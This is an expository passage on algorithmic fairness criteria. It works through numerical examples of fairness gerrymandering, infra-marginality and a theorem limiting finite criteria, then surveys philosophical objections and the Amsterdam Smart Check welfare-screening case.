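A model can treat women and men alike on average, and young and old alike on average, and still exclude young women altogether. Suppose a lender has 400 applicants, 100 in each combination of sex and age, and approves all the older women and all the younger men:

| Approved | Younger | Older | Both ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Men | 100% | 0% | 50% |
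| Both sexes | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If half of the applicants in each combination of sex and age would repay, the rule also satisfies equalized odds and predictive parity by sex and by age. The lender approves half of the women who would repay and half of the men who would repay, and half of the approved applicants in each group repay. An auditor who checked sex and age separately would find no disparity in these statistics.

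This lender's decisions are no better than chance, but a more accurate model can have the same fault. Suppose 50 older women, 50 younger men, 50 younger women and 50 older men would repay, and the model approves 45 in each of the first two groups and 25 in each of the last two. It then approves 70% of the people who would repay in each sex and each age group, but only 50% of the younger women who would repay, compared with 90% of the older women.

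Kearns and colleagues studied this problem in 2018 under the name "fairness gerrymandering", after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. Checking combinations of characteristics as well is difficult because their number grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no characteristics give 1,024 complete combinations, so a dataset of 4,000 people would average about four people in each. With so few people, some groups would show large gaps by chance.

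The characteristic that reveals the problem may be one that the law does not protect, such as the test score in the job advert. An auditor who checked every combination of sex, race and age would miss the exclusion of skilled women unless they also divided people by skill.

Dutta and colleagues describe a version that is even harder to find, because both pieces of information are inside a single feature. For example, one digit of a postcode might reveal a person's race and another something unrelated to race. If the decision depends on the combination of the two digits, comparing people with the same postcode shows no racial gap, because they all have the same race and get the same decision. Treating the digits as separate features would expose the gap, but an auditor would need a reason to try it.

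### Unequal error rates under one threshold

Error rates can also mislead by differing between groups that face the same standard, a problem called infra-marginality. A lender's standard is its cutoff, or margin, but its false positive rate also depends on applicants far from the cutoff. One group may have a larger share of these applicants than another.

Suppose a lender knows each applicant's true risk of default and refuses anyone whose risk is 50% or more. In this example, a positive is a predicted default:

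| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with 20% risk, all approved | 500 | 800 |
| Applicants with 60% risk, all refused | 500 | 200 |
| Would repay | 600 | 720 |
| Would repay but refused | 200 | 80 |
| False positive rate | 33% | 11% |
| False negative rate | 25% | 57% |

The lender treats people with equal risk the same, but good borrowers in group 1 are three times as likely to be refused. The error rates differ in the same directions as those ProPublica found for COMPAS, although this similarity alone doesn't show that COMPAS scores reflected true risks.

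The lender could bring group 1's false positive rate down to 11% by approving two-thirds of that group's applicants with 60% risk while still refusing everyone in group 2 with the same risk. The false positive rates would then match because the lender held the two groups to different standards. Corbett-Davies and Goel argued in 2018 that infra-marginality makes equalized odds a poor test of fairness. Baer and colleagues agreed, and preferred criteria that suit the case and account for the kind of information a model uses.

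A common threshold does not prove fairness either. Suppose the 500 applicants in group 1 with an apparent risk of 60% are a mixture of 250 people with a 30% risk and 250 with a 90% risk, and the lender never collected the record that would separate them. The score is still calibrated, because 300 of the 500 default, and the lender applies one cutoff to everybody. But it rejects the 250 applicants with a 30% risk, who would have received loans if it had collected that record. With the record, group 1's false positive rate would have been 4%.

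Data on American credit scores suggest that both mechanisms can operate together. Hardt and colleagues examined 301,536 scores from 2003, counting people as defaulters if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account over the following 18 to 24 months. Among people who would not have defaulted, black people were much less likely to qualify under a single cutoff than white or Asian people. The scores were also less accurate for minority groups than for white people, so differences in risk may not explain the whole gap.

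Hardt and colleagues still wanted equal error rates, because requiring them would give lenders an incentive to collect better data. In their calculation, lenders earned 99.3% of the maximum profit with a single cutoff for everyone, 92.8% under equal opportunity, 80.2% under equalized odds and 69.8% under demographic parity. The incentive is a reasonable argument for requiring equal error rates, but it doesn't make a gap in error rates evidence of a double standard.

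### The Pokémon theorem

Adding criteria to the ones in these examples would still not be enough to show that a model is fair. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that no finite list of criteria can rule out every difference between two groups.

Their proof treats a criterion as a comparison of averages. Demographic parity, for example, assigns a 1 to every approved applicant and a 0 to everyone else, then compares the average for women with that for men. Other criteria assign different numbers.

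A small example shows the geometry. Suppose lending records contain only two facts about each person, employment and housing:

| | Women | Men | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed homeowner | 35% | 25% | +10 |
| Employed renter | 15% | 25% | −10 |
| Self-employed homeowner | 15% | 25% | −10 |
| Self-employed renter | 35% | 25% | +10 |

The last column is a vector, δ = (10, −10, −10, 10). The share of employed people corresponds to the direction (1, 1, 0, 0). Multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results gives 10 − 10 = 0, so the same share of women and men are employed. The direction for the share of homeowners, (1, 0, 1, 0), also gives zero. Both directions are at right angles to δ, so these two comparisons do not reveal the differences in δ. But a model that approves only employed homeowners and self-employed renters, which corresponds to the direction (1, 0,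 0, 1), approves 70% of women and 50% of men.

Smola and Smola do the same for data of any kind. They use a mathematical tool called a characteristic kernel, which turns each group's whole distribution of features into a vector, such that two groups have the same vector only if they have the same distribution. The space of vectors can have infinitely many dimensions. The proof is then short:

1. Let δ be the difference between the two groups' vectors. The groups differ, so δ is not zero.
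2. Let v₁, ..., vₘ be the directions of the criteria on the list. A model that meets them all has ⟨vᵢ, δ⟩ = 0 for each one, where the brackets denote the multiply-and-add operation above.
3. Take the direction of δ itself, scaled to length 1: w = δ/‖δ‖. It is at right angles to every criterion on the list.
4. The comparison along w gives ⟨w, δ⟩ = ‖δ‖, which is greater than zero. So w is a criterion that the groups violate.

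Adding w to the list doesn't rule out differences between other pairs of groups. Smola and Smola show that when features can take infinitely many values, as income roughly can, every finite list has some pair of groups that satisfies it and still differs. This holds even when the groups have equal base rates. Similar arguments apply to criteria that compare people with the same outcome, such as equalized odds. An infinite list can cover every direction, but requiring a score to satisfy such a list for two of independence, separation and sufficiency brings back the conflicts between them.

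A longer list does help, though. Smola and Smola ranked directions by how much people's data vary along them, pooling both groups. Write λⱼ for the variance along the jth direction. The best m criteria, in the sense of leaving the smallest worst case, are the first m directions on this ranking. Any other m criteria leave some direction among the top m + 1 unchecked. In general the worst case is Rλʳ for the first unchecked direction, where R and r limit how much of the difference can lie where the data vary little. The values R = 2 and r = 1/2 cover every pair of groups, so the remaining difference is at most

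2√λₘ₊₁

If the next variance on the ranking is a quarter as large, the limit is half as large.

They also measured how much of the difference between groups remained in three real datasets. For women and men in American census data, 12 criteria left 10% of the squared difference, or about a third of the difference itself. Reaching the same 10% took 30 criteria for white and non-white Californians, and only 2 for black and white defendants in the COMPAS data. A single criterion built from the measured difference between the two groups did better than any of these lists, leaving no difference they could distinguish from noise.

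### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem concerns differences in the groups' data, but a particular model may ignore most of them. If a lender uses only income and debt, a difference in height between women and men cannot affect its decisions. A few comparisons can also be enough to check a specific criterion. For a fixed yes-or-no model and two groups, checking demographic parity takes one comparison and checking equalized odds takes two. With only four kinds of applicant, as in the table above, three well-chosen comparisons would show whether the groups' data match completely.

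Even a difference that affects decisions may not be unfair. In the census data, the comparison that best separated women from men correlated most strongly with hours worked. In the COMPAS data, the comparison that best separated black from white defendants correlated most strongly with age. Whether a lender or a judge should take these into account is a moral question, and Smola and Smola accept that the importance of a difference depends on the application. Their term for everything that remains, "residual unfairness", therefore overstates what they measured, and "residual difference" would be more accurate.

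The theorem also misses some unfairness. For the lender who approved only older women and younger men, δ is zero because the female and male applicants had exactly the same ages. The lender's rule was unfair because it used sex directly, a case that Smola and Smola set aside. Their framework also leaves out causal criteria, so it cannot distinguish between the two versions of the job advert.

The theorem does not favour experts over metrics either. A loan officer who inspects a model for a week also makes a finite number of checks, probably fewer than a computer would. The census and COMPAS results suggest that choosing a check well can matter more than making many, but Smola and Smola calculated their best criterion from the data, without help from anyone who knew about lending or courts. To contribute more, an expert would have to recognise which differences matter or know something that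 the data do not contain.

### The missing information

The examples in this section show what that knowledge might be. An auditor would need to find out:

- how each recorded value came about, such as whether a low test score means little skill or few mistakes
- which features the job or loan really requires
- which combinations of characteristics, protected or not, might pick out people whom the model treats badly
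- whether another record would separate applicants who now appear equally risky
- whether a difference between groups should affect the decision at all.

Some of this information can be found without a domain expert. An auditor could look up what the test's scores count in its manual, and a statistician could search for combinations with unusual refusal rates. A loan officer is more likely to know that a certain document distinguishes good borrowers from bad ones in a group the lender has little data on. The last item is partly a moral judgement, on which professional experience gives no special authority. The proofs show that the statistics lack this information, but only studies of real people can show whether professionals have it and would use it when inspecting a model.

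## Philosophical and sociological objections to the criteria

An auditor who had all of this information would still have to decide whether an unequal error rate is a moral problem. Some philosophers deny that it is a problem in itself. Sociologists and legal scholars more often object that the criteria test a model apart from the institution that uses it and the history behind its data. A few of the objections are reasons not to measure group statistics at all, but most are only reasons not to let one statistic settle whether a model is fair, or not to use the model.

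### People, coins and rooms

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested the criteria on a prediction task so simple that unfairness seems impossible. Each person receives a random coin and enters one of two rooms, also at random. The coins have different biases, and each is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. A predictor uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5.

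Suppose 20 people end up in each room and the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 0.75, 8 at 0.125 | 10 at 0.6, 10 at 0.4 |
| Base rate (heads) | 50% | 50% |
| Selection rate (predicted heads) | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Average score, coins that land heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
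| Average score, coins that land tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

The predictor violates ten of the eleven criteria that Hedden lists, including demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity, and satisfies only calibration within groups. Yet it does not use room membership, and no other predictor could be expected to do better. The violations occur because Room B has more coins close to 0.5, which are harder to predict. The impossibility theorems do not explain them, since the base rates are equal. Hedden concludes that none of the ten criteria is necessary for fairness.

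One possible case is enough to refute a claim of necessity, but Hedden admits that this one is unrealistic. If forty people with these coins split at random into two rooms of twenty, the chance that one room gets all the coins labelled 0.75 and 0.125 is about 1 in 69 billion. Large random groups nearly always contain similar mixtures of coins, so gaps this wide between them would be good reason to doubt that the groups were random. Race and sex are not random in this sense, since they influence both people's features and their outcomes.

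Hedden accepts that violating one of the ten criteria can be prima facie evidence of unfairness. The strength of this evidence depends partly on how many clear and unclear cases each group contains. A loan officer might know, for instance, that seasonal workers' incomes are hard to predict from any record the bank holds.

### The reply that people are not coins

In *People are not coins*, Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) objected that a defendant's risk score, unlike a coin's label, does not describe that individual alone. Someone could toss a coin a thousand times and count the results, but nobody can release a defendant a thousand times, so the score comes from the records of other people who resemble the defendant.

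Viganò and colleagues compare two ways of pricing car insurance. One model uses only the driver's own past driving, while the other uses the records of many people, including some of the same age and sex, so a careful driver may pay more because of what others did. Several philosophers hold that people have a claim to be treated as individuals, though stronger reasons can override it. For example, an emergency doctor may use group statistics to save a patient. On this view, any score that relies on other people's records needs a justification. Viganò and colleagues suggest that the justification may hold only if the harm from mistakes is proportionate across groups. Equalized odds could then be necessary for COMPAS even though it is unnecessary for predictions about coins.

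Fleisher, in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, responded with a different coin example. The coins are made in factory runs, all the coins in a run have the same bias, and each coin's label is based on how earlier coins from its run landed. The scores now depend on the records of others, and the prediction still seems fair. This doesn't quite answer the objection, because nobody in the new example is penalized for another person's conduct.

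Hedden's own paper contains a harder case for Viganò and colleagues. A calibrated model predicts loan defaults from any set of features, and the applicants are randomly assigned to two rooms. The model's error rates may differ between the rooms. It may also be unfair in some other way, perhaps because its predictions about applicants rely on other people's records. But it is hard to see how it could be unfair to anyone because they are in room B. Viganò and colleagues have shown that the coin example does not settle whether the criteria are necessary for groups such as race, but they have not shown that any criterion is necessary.

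### Whether calibration is an exception

Hedden thinks calibration may be necessary for fairness because without it the same score would be evidence of different things in different groups. Fleisher offers a counterexample in which a city is deciding which houses to treat for lead paint, which is more common in homes with black owners. Treatment is cheap and missing a house could poison a child, so the city gives every house the top score of 10 and treats them all. A score of 10 then corresponds to a higher chance of lead in black-owned homes, which violates sufficiency, yet nobody has grounds to complain. A defender of calibration could reply that giving every house a 10 is a decision to treat them all and hardly a prediction.

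*Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* compares algorithms with ordinary hiring. If an employer's judgements of candidates are not calibrated across groups, we don't usually conclude from that alone that the judgements are unfairly biased, and it is hard to see why we should judge an algorithm differently.

Calibration also depends on the choice of groups. A score can be calibrated for women and for men but not for tenants. Calibration for every possible group would require perfect prediction, because the people who will default are a group, and a score calibrated within that group would have to be 1 for all of them.

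Calibration is also not enough for fairness. Fleisher retells an example in which a bank scores mortgage applicants by postcode alone to exclude black neighbourhoods. If black and white applicants from the same postcode default at similar rates, the score satisfies sufficiency. A loan officer who knew the city would probably see at once that the bank was refusing applicants from black neighbourhoods, but comparing approval rates by race would also expose the problem.

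### Hellman's defence of error rates

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) argued that calibration and predictive parity concern what to believe about a person, whereas fairness usually concerns how to treat them. In one of her examples, a mother finds a bat in the house where her baby sleeps. The baby almost certainly does not have rabies, but the doctor recommends injections anyway because untreated rabies is fatal. In another, a juror who is 75% sure that John punched Bill should acquit John in a criminal trial but find him liable in a civil one, because wrongly convicting someone of a crime is much worse than wrongly acquitting them.

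Since what we ought to do depends on how much harm each kind of error does, Hellman uses the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate. In ProPublica's figures this is 45/28, or 1.6, for black defendants and 23/48, or 0.5, for white ones. The county seems to have been more willing to flag a harmless black defendant than a harmless white one in order to avoid missing someone who would reoffend.

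But unequal ratios can arise without any such double standard. The lender in the earlier example of infra-marginality applied one cutoff to everybody, yet its ratios were 33/25, or 1.3, for one group and 11/57, or 0.2, for the other. Hellman's claim is consistent with this example, because she takes unequal ratios only as a reason to suspect that the data are biased or that the score compounds an earlier injustice, and does not say that the inequality is itself unfair.

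Hellman's preferred remedy is better prediction, if necessary by using race to determine which other features count in the model. Housing instability, for example, might predict reoffending among white people but not among black people. A probation officer might suggest why housing matters differently in the two groups, but a statistician could find the pattern without knowing the reason. Hellman argues that American discrimination law allows more of this use of race than many designers assume.

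### Criteria as evidence

Hedden and Hellman both accept that a violated criterion can be a warning sign. Fleisher builds a general account on this idea, in which meeting a criterion is potential evidence that a model is fair and violating it is potential evidence that it is unfair, but neither is conclusive. Similarly, detectives have good reason to look for fingerprints on a murder weapon, even though a murderer can wear gloves and an innocent person's knife can be stolen.

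How much a gap should change an auditor's mind depends on how often fair and unfair models would produce one. In terms of odds:

odds of unfairness after the finding = odds before × P(gap | unfair) / P(gap | fair)

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a lending model is unfair, and then finds a large gap in false positive rates. She believes that 80% of unfair models would show such a gap. If the two groups' finances differ so much that 40% of fair models would show it too, the chance that the model is unfair rises only to 33%. If the groups' finances are similar and only 5% of fair models would show it, the chance rises to 80%. The same model statistics therefore support different conclusions, depending on the auditor's background knowledge.

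Fleisher divides that knowledge into the moral principles that apply to the decision and the social and causal facts around it. An auditor should be able to use both to work out what results to expect from a fair model. If people use a credit score to judge whether they can afford a loan, a given score should mean the same for everyone. When base rates differ between groups, such a score will have unequal false positive rates, so the unequal rates are not evidence of unfairness. In decisions about jail before trial, Fleisher gives false positives more weight than calibration, because the people wrongly flagged may lose their liberty. But if a court flags people to offer them free anger-management counselling, a higher false positive rate among men does them little harm.

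Some philosophers say that each criterion is a necessary condition of fairness in its own context. Fleisher replies that counterexamples are easy to construct within a single context. For example, equal error rates may seem right for a scheme that pays pupils to stay in school. But if the school openly aims the money at black pupils to redress past disadvantage, the error rates will differ, and the scheme may still be fair. Fleisher acknowledges that this example depends on accepting affirmative action.

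The evidence account gives domain experts the clearest role of all these positions. Fleisher names them, along with developers and stakeholders, as people whose background knowledge determines what a gap means. A loan officer, for example, could say who applies for which loans and why. But her beliefs may be wrong. An officer who thinks one group is unreliable will expect even a fair model to reject its members often, and will dismiss a gap that ought to worry her. Companies can also invent an innocent explanation for any result after seeing it. Writing down the expected results beforehand would make this harder.

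### Levelling down

If a gap in error rates is only evidence of unfairness, removing the gap may not remove the unfairness. A court could equalise the false positive rates of COMPAS by raising white defendants' scores until their rate reached 45%. It would then wrongly flag more than 300 additional white defendants and still wrongly flag the same 805 black defendants. Fleisher calls this "news management" because it improves the evidence about COMPAS without improving anyone's treatment.

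Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell made levelling down their main charge against the field in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023). They argued that methods that enforce parity often reach it by making predictions worse for the better-served group, and sometimes for everyone. Withholding information at random, a method Pleiss and colleagues studied, is a clear example. Philosophers have long raised the same objection to equality as an ideal: it is hard to say what is good about a change that makes some people worse off and nobody better off. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (2022) similarly argues that the algorithm Hardt and colleagues proposed for enforcing equalized odds often fails to produce the fair outcomes that motivated it, and can harm the people its users wanted to protect.

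Mittelstadt and colleagues would set minimum rates instead of equal ones. A hospital might require a cancer model to find at least 90% of cancers in every group, and work to improve the model for any group where it falls short. Lowering the threshold for that group would find more cancers but also lead to more unnecessary biopsies, so a minimum detection rate needs a limit on the false positive rate.

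Enforcing parity does not always level down. When a bank has a fixed number of loans to give, a loan that one applicant loses goes to another, who benefits. Requiring equal error rates can also push a company to collect better data, as Hardt and colleagues hoped. The objection is to enforcing parity and does not apply to measuring it. An auditor can detect levelling down without a domain expert by comparing each group's error rates before and after enforcement. Clinicians are more useful for deciding how many missed cancers or needless biopsies are acceptable.

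### What the records measure

In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) trace the disagreement over criteria to beliefs about data. They distinguish three spaces. The construct space contains the qualities that ought to determine a decision, such as an applicant's perseverance. The observed space contains what someone could record, such as answers to a questionnaire about perseverance. The decision space contains the results, such as a college offer.

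They define fairness as treating similar people similarly. If d measures the distance between two people in the construct space and D the distance between the decisions they receive, a rule f is fair when

d(x, y) ≤ ε implies D(f(x), f(y)) ≤ ε′

for some small ε and ε′. The difficulty is that nobody can observe d. To guarantee fairness, a designer has to assume that distances between people in the records are nearly the same as the real distances. Friedler and colleagues call this worldview "what you see is what you get". The rival worldview, "we're all equal", holds that groups have similar abilities for the task and that any difference in the records comes from the recording.

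Suppose pupils from two schools average 60 and 50 on the questionnaire. These scores are consistent with both worldviews. According to the first, pupils from the lower-scoring school really have less perseverance, and admitting the same share from each school turns away better applicants. According to the second, the questionnaire underestimates their perseverance by ten points, and equal admission rates correct the error.

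These are extreme positions, and the questionnaire might instead underrate one school by four points. Taking the scores at face value and admitting equal shares would then both be wrong, and someone would have to estimate the distortion. A tutor who has taught pupils from both schools might have a useful opinion, but the tutor knows them through essays, grades and conversation, which are also imperfect records.

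Outcomes can mislead in the same way, as Buyl and De Bie (2022) point out in *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness*. An arrest is a proxy label, a recorded stand-in for what matters, which here is whether someone committed an offence. Suppose 400 of 1,000 people in each of two districts commit an offence, and a model flags exactly those 400. Police arrest 300 of the offenders in the heavily patrolled district and 200 in the other. Measured against arrest records, the model has a false positive rate of 100/700, or 14%, in the patrolled district and 200/800, or 25%, in the other. A perfect model therefore appears biased against the district with fewer patrols. A model that flagged only the people later arrested would show no errors in either district, yet it would flag 300 people in one and 200 in the other, although both have the same number of offenders.

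This problem affects every criterion that uses outcomes, including equalized odds and calibration. A police officer would know where the patrols go, which an auditor needs to know, but the officer may also have made the arrests.

### What a group is

Group criteria also rely on unexamined definitions of the groups. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann questioned this in *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?* (2020), aiming mainly at causal criteria. An arrow in a causal graph from sex to choice of university department, for example, implies that sex could change while the rest of society stayed the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that being a woman in a particular society partly consists of facts like which subjects teachers steer girls towards and what employers expect of mothers, so these facts are not separate effects of sex.

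If they are right, comparing men and women who applied to the same department may remove part of the difference it was supposed to examine. Whether to adjust for department is then a moral question about what the university owes to women, which a better causal graph would not resolve.

An auditor can still do useful work without a complete theory of sex or race. If recruiters react to names, the relevant record is the race that a name suggests to them, which is what the experiments with randomised names measured. But the argument does mean that a gap "by race" is ambiguous until whoever reports it says which record of race they used and why it matters for the decision.

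Buyl and De Bie add that sorting people into groups is difficult in practice. Sexual orientation is private, disability covers very different conditions, and people may report their ethnicity differently at different times and places. Members of disadvantaged groups may also have good reasons not to give this information to a company. Experts can sometimes do without it. An occupational therapist could notice that a timed typing test excludes people with a tremor, even if the employer has no record of disability. But an expert who guesses applicants' ethnicity from their names is also sorting them into groups, though less openly and probably less accurately.

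### Five abstraction traps

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) drew on the sociology of technology in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*. Computer scientists usually simplify a problem by leaving out its surroundings, and the paper describes five ways in which this goes wrong for fairness:

- **Framing trap:** examining the model without the system around it. Buyl and De Bie cite an experiment in which people saw an algorithm's risk assessment and then gave their own. On average they rated black defendants as riskier than the algorithm had, and white defendants as less risky. Equal treatment by the algorithm would not have guaranteed equal treatment by these people.
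- **Portability trap:** moving a model or a fairness method to a setting where its assumptions fail. The use of COMPAS on defendants awaiting trial, which Flores and colleagues questioned, may be a case of this.
- **Formalism trap:** expecting a formula to capture all of fairness, including fair procedure. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, mentions automated systems that accused people of welfare fraud, often from flawed data, and gave them no chance to appeal. Accusing the same share of innocent people in every group would not have made that fair.
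- **Ripple effect trap:** overlooking how people change their behaviour once the model arrives. One video-interview product gave much higher scores to the same recording when testers digitally added a bookshelf behind the candidate. Applicants who hear of this will rearrange their rooms, and the scores will then partly measure who has heard.
- **Solutionism trap:** assuming that the problem calls for a model. Narayanan cites work by Juan Carlos Perdomo showing that a welfare programme can sometimes do more good by paying for extra places than by predicting more accurately who needs them most.

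The framing trap is a reason to measure more. When Kentucky introduced a risk score for bail, white defendants benefited more than black defendants, because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban areas. Researchers could discover this only by comparing the judges' decisions, rather than the scores, across groups. Repeating the measurements after a model goes into use would also reveal some ripple effects.

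The formalism trap is harder to fix with statistics, since counting appeals does not show whether anyone listened to them, which a caseworker or defence lawyer is likely to know. Both kinds of audit may fail to address solutionism if the organisation has already bought the model and asks only whether it works fairly.

Buyl and De Bie describe two further weaknesses of the criteria. The first is that companies can test only for the biases they have thought of. One technology worker told researchers that you learn of the rest when "someone raises hell online". Exploratory audits are meant mainly to find such unforeseen problems, though nothing in the philosophical argument shows that experts can do it. The second is that a company can abuse the criteria by choosing whichever definition of fairness its model already satisfies, although it could choose a friendly expert just as easily.

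### Formal and substantive fairness

Green (2021) argues in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* that the conflict between criteria looks inescapable because people look only at the moment of decision. This limits them to formal fairness, which concerns whether a procedure treats people alike. Substantive fairness also covers the social hierarchies that made those people differ and how the decision affects their lives.

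In decisions about jail before trial, the criteria conflict because arrest rates differ between black and white defendants, and the conflict is serious because a high score can put someone in jail. Green's approach would change both conditions. Governments could reduce the disadvantages behind the difference in arrests, and courts could respond to a high score with support instead of detention. The criteria would still conflict as long as base rates differed, but a false positive would no longer put anyone in jail.

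Hedden gives similar practical advice but starts from a very different position. A congestion charge may burden poor drivers, but a city can cut their taxes instead of complicating the charge. In the same way, Hedden would often leave a fair predictor alone and change the thresholds, the policy or the wider society. Hedden admits the obvious difficulty that the people who build a predictor rarely control any of these. For example, a court's software team still has to choose a score even though it cannot reform policing.

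Narayanan goes further, regarding fairness as a property of the whole decision-making system, so asking whether an algorithm alone is fair is close to a category error. In this view, fairness metrics can still help with diagnosis, but nobody should impose them as constraints. The essay also gives the campaign for fair algorithms some credit. Amazon abandoned a CV-screening tool because of gender bias, and British police changed a risk tool over concerns that it flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods.

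Hiring software is Narayanan's main example of what the focus on groups leaves out. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of none that has let independent auditors check whether its product predicts job performance. Passing a bias audit doesn't show that it does, since even a lottery could pass one. Some of these products score people on how long they wait before popping a virtual balloon. An experienced recruiter could reasonably ask what that has to do with working in a shop, but group criteria don't test whether a measure is relevant to the job. Still, employers with their own recruiters have bought such products, perhaps because they save money.

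Other objections would remain even if the model predicted well. Narayanan points out that if ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS, people could still argue that the state should not jail anyone for what they might do. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked survey respondents to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. They concluded that even short detention is so harmful that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it, and that no existing risk tool can identify people who pose such a risk. A judge or defence lawyer who audited COMPAS might well raise this objection, but only if the county had asked whether to use the score at all.

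## Data from real systems: Amsterdam's welfare screening and a US health algorithm

Amsterdam's welfare department asked outsiders whether it should use a model at all, and the group representing welfare recipients said no. The city tried the model on real applicants anyway in 2023 and gave it up the same year.

Few public bodies have let outsiders see as much of a failed project as Amsterdam did. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that European privacy law barred the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists sent their tests to city officials, who ran them and returned the totals. The journalists had to place some trust in the officials, and the city could not reproduce all of its own earlier results. But the totals broadly agree with the city's unflattering internal reports.

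### How Smart Check worked

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and passes doubtful ones to an investigator, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. The city finds nothing wrong in more than half of these investigations, according to figures in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019, the city began designing a model, Smart Check, to take over the caseworker's first screening. It wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated.

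Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the model, which used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes because these can reveal ethnicity. They chose a type of model that lets staff see how it arrived at a score. Any application scoring above 0.56 went to an investigator.

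The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. The label, "investigation-worthy", was a proxy because it recorded what an official concluded about a file. The city admitted that staff interpreted the term subjectively. If staff had judged non-Dutch applicants more harshly, the model could learn to do the same from features that differ between the groups. The training data were also unlike ordinary applications, since more than half of the cases carried the label, whereas caseworkers normally flagged around 7% of people.

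### Different verdicts on the same model

Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the city's original model:

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate (flagged) | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False positive share | 17.68% | 13.70% |

The false positive share is the number of wrongly flagged people divided by everyone in the group, including people who did warrant investigation. It equals the selection rate multiplied by the false discovery rate. It also equals the false positive rate multiplied by the share of people who did not warrant investigation, and this gives the base rates:

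Non-Dutch: 1 − 17.68/43.88 = 59.7%

Dutch: 1 − 13.70/25.86 = 47.0%

From these one can fill in the rest of the confusion matrix, here for 1,000 applicants in each group:

| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Warranted investigation, flagged | 354 | 209 |
| Warranted investigation, missed | 243 | 261 |
| Did not warrant it, flagged | 177 | 137 |
| Did not warrant it, not flagged | 226 | 393 |

By demographic parity, the model is biased against non-Dutch applicants, whom it flagged about 1.5 times as often as Dutch applicants. The gap in false positive rates is larger. Among applicants with nothing to investigate, non-Dutch applicants were 1.7 times as likely to be flagged. By false discovery rate, however, the model is biased against Dutch applicants, because its flags on them were more often wrong. The model also missed 56% of the Dutch applicants who warranted investigation and 41% of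 the non-Dutch ones. When base rates differ, Chouldechova's identity implies that a model cannot eliminate all these gaps at once unless it makes no false positives.

Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share. Officials reasoned that a needless investigation harms the person investigated, and that this burden should fall equally on each group. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it focused too narrowly on efficiency.

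However, their measure allows a higher false positive rate in a group with a higher base rate. Suppose the city had cut wrongful flags among non-Dutch applicants from 177 to 137 per 1,000, to match the Dutch figure. Only 403 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants did not warrant investigation, so their false positive rate would still have been 34%, compared with 26% for Dutch applicants. The criterion would have been met, but an innocent non-Dutch applicant would still have been 1.3 times as likely to be flagged as an innocent Dutch one. The base rates also came from officials' own judgements. If those officials had been too suspicious of non-Dutch applicants, some of the 354 flags counted as correct were wrong too, and readers could not tell this from the table.

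It is not certain which applicants the percentages describe. The city returned results for three datasets: the training and test data, a "pre-pilot" set of recent applications, and the live pilot. Lighthouse Reports attributes the percentages to the original model but does not name the dataset. The ratio of the false positive shares, 1.29, matches Lighthouse's statement that the model wrongly selected non-Dutch applicants 30% more often in the pre-pilot. But the base rates of 60% and 47% look much more like those of the training and test data, so they probably are not the rates among ordinary applicants.

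This matters most for the false discovery rate. Suppose only 7% of each group warranted investigation and the model's error rates stayed the same. About 91% of flags on non-Dutch applicants would then be wrong, compared with 89% for Dutch applicants. Non-Dutch applicants would fare slightly worse by this measure too, and the model would flag far too many people in both groups.

### Reweighting and the live pilot

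The pre-pilot used applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined those the model had flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Besides the gap by citizenship, they found that the model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women.

To correct this, the city reweighted the training data. Reweighting makes some past cases count for more than others when the model learns. Take an invented set of 400 non-Western cases, 240 of them investigation-worthy, and 600 Western cases, 270 of them investigation-worthy. Overall, 51% have the label. A common formula, which Kamiran and Calders described in 2012, divides the number of cases one would expect if nationality and label were unrelated by the actual number:

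| | Investigation-worthy | Not investigation-worthy |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Western | 204/240 = 0.85 | 196/160 = 1.23 |
| Western | 306/270 = 1.13 | 294/330 = 0.89 |

With these weights, 51% of each group has the label, so features that merely distinguish the groups are less useful to the model. Amsterdam also lowered the weights for non-Western applicants with the label and Western applicants without it, and raised them for non-Western applicants without the label and Western applicants with it.

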